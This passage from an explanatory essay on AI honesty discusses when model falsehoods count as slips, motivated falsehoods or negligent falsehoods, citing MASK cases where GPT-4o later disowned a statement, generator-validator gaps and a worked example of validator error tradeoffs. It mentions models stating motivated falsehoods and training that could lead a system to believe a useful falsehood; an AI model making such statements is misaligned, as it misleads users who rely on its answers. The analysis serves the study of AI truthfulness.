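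By these tests, the false explanations about primes and senators are mostly slips. The models could usually reject them, no one gained from them, and reasoning before answering prevented most of them. The MASK cases fit motivated falsehood best, especially where GPT-4o later disowned its statement. Most of the generator-validator gaps in studies of trivia and similar facts remain unclassified, because the researchers recorded an answer and a verdict without varying the incentives or offering other candidate answers. Some of those gaps will be forced guesses, and in others the validator will be wrong.

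### Whether a model should check first

A model that didn't know its answer was wrong may still be at fault if it could easily have found out. Evans and colleagues call a statement a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and it should have been feasible for the system to recognize this. Feasibility depends on the information available to the system and on what AI systems of the time can do. The standard does not depend on what the system believed or why it made the statement, so it can apply to slips as well as lies.

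Asking one yes/no question takes far less effort than most searches, so by this standard there is a good case for checking a date before stating it. But the check is of little use if it is unreliable. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, and its validator rejects 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, roughly as GPT-4 did with other models' trivia answers in 2023. The validator would reject 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 18 of the 90 right ones. Withholding all 26 would reduce the error rate among the remaining answers from 10% to 2.7%, but more than two-thirds of the withheld answers would have been right.

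A model may find its own mistakes harder to detect than another model's, which would worsen the tradeoff between catching errors and rejecting correct answers. A rejection is therefore a better reason to look the answer up or express doubt than to withhold it. How much checking is reasonable also depends on the harm a mistake could do. Even a validator with many false alarms may be worth using for a drug dose, since a wrong one can injure someone, whereas a wrong year for Iapetus probably won't.

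If the model has checked the year and got a "No", stating "1672" without qualification is much harder to defend. The model doesn't have to explain what is wrong with the year, and work by Saunders and colleagues suggests that it sometimes couldn't. But it could still tell the user that the year failed its check.

Requiring a model to be consistent would be a poor substitute for requiring that its answers be checked. Evans and colleagues warn that if developers reward both honesty and a useful falsehood, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Training a validator to approve whatever the generator writes carries a similar risk, because the model would then confirm "1672". Developers decide what to train and whether a check runs before an answer reaches the user, so they are mainly responsible for checking.
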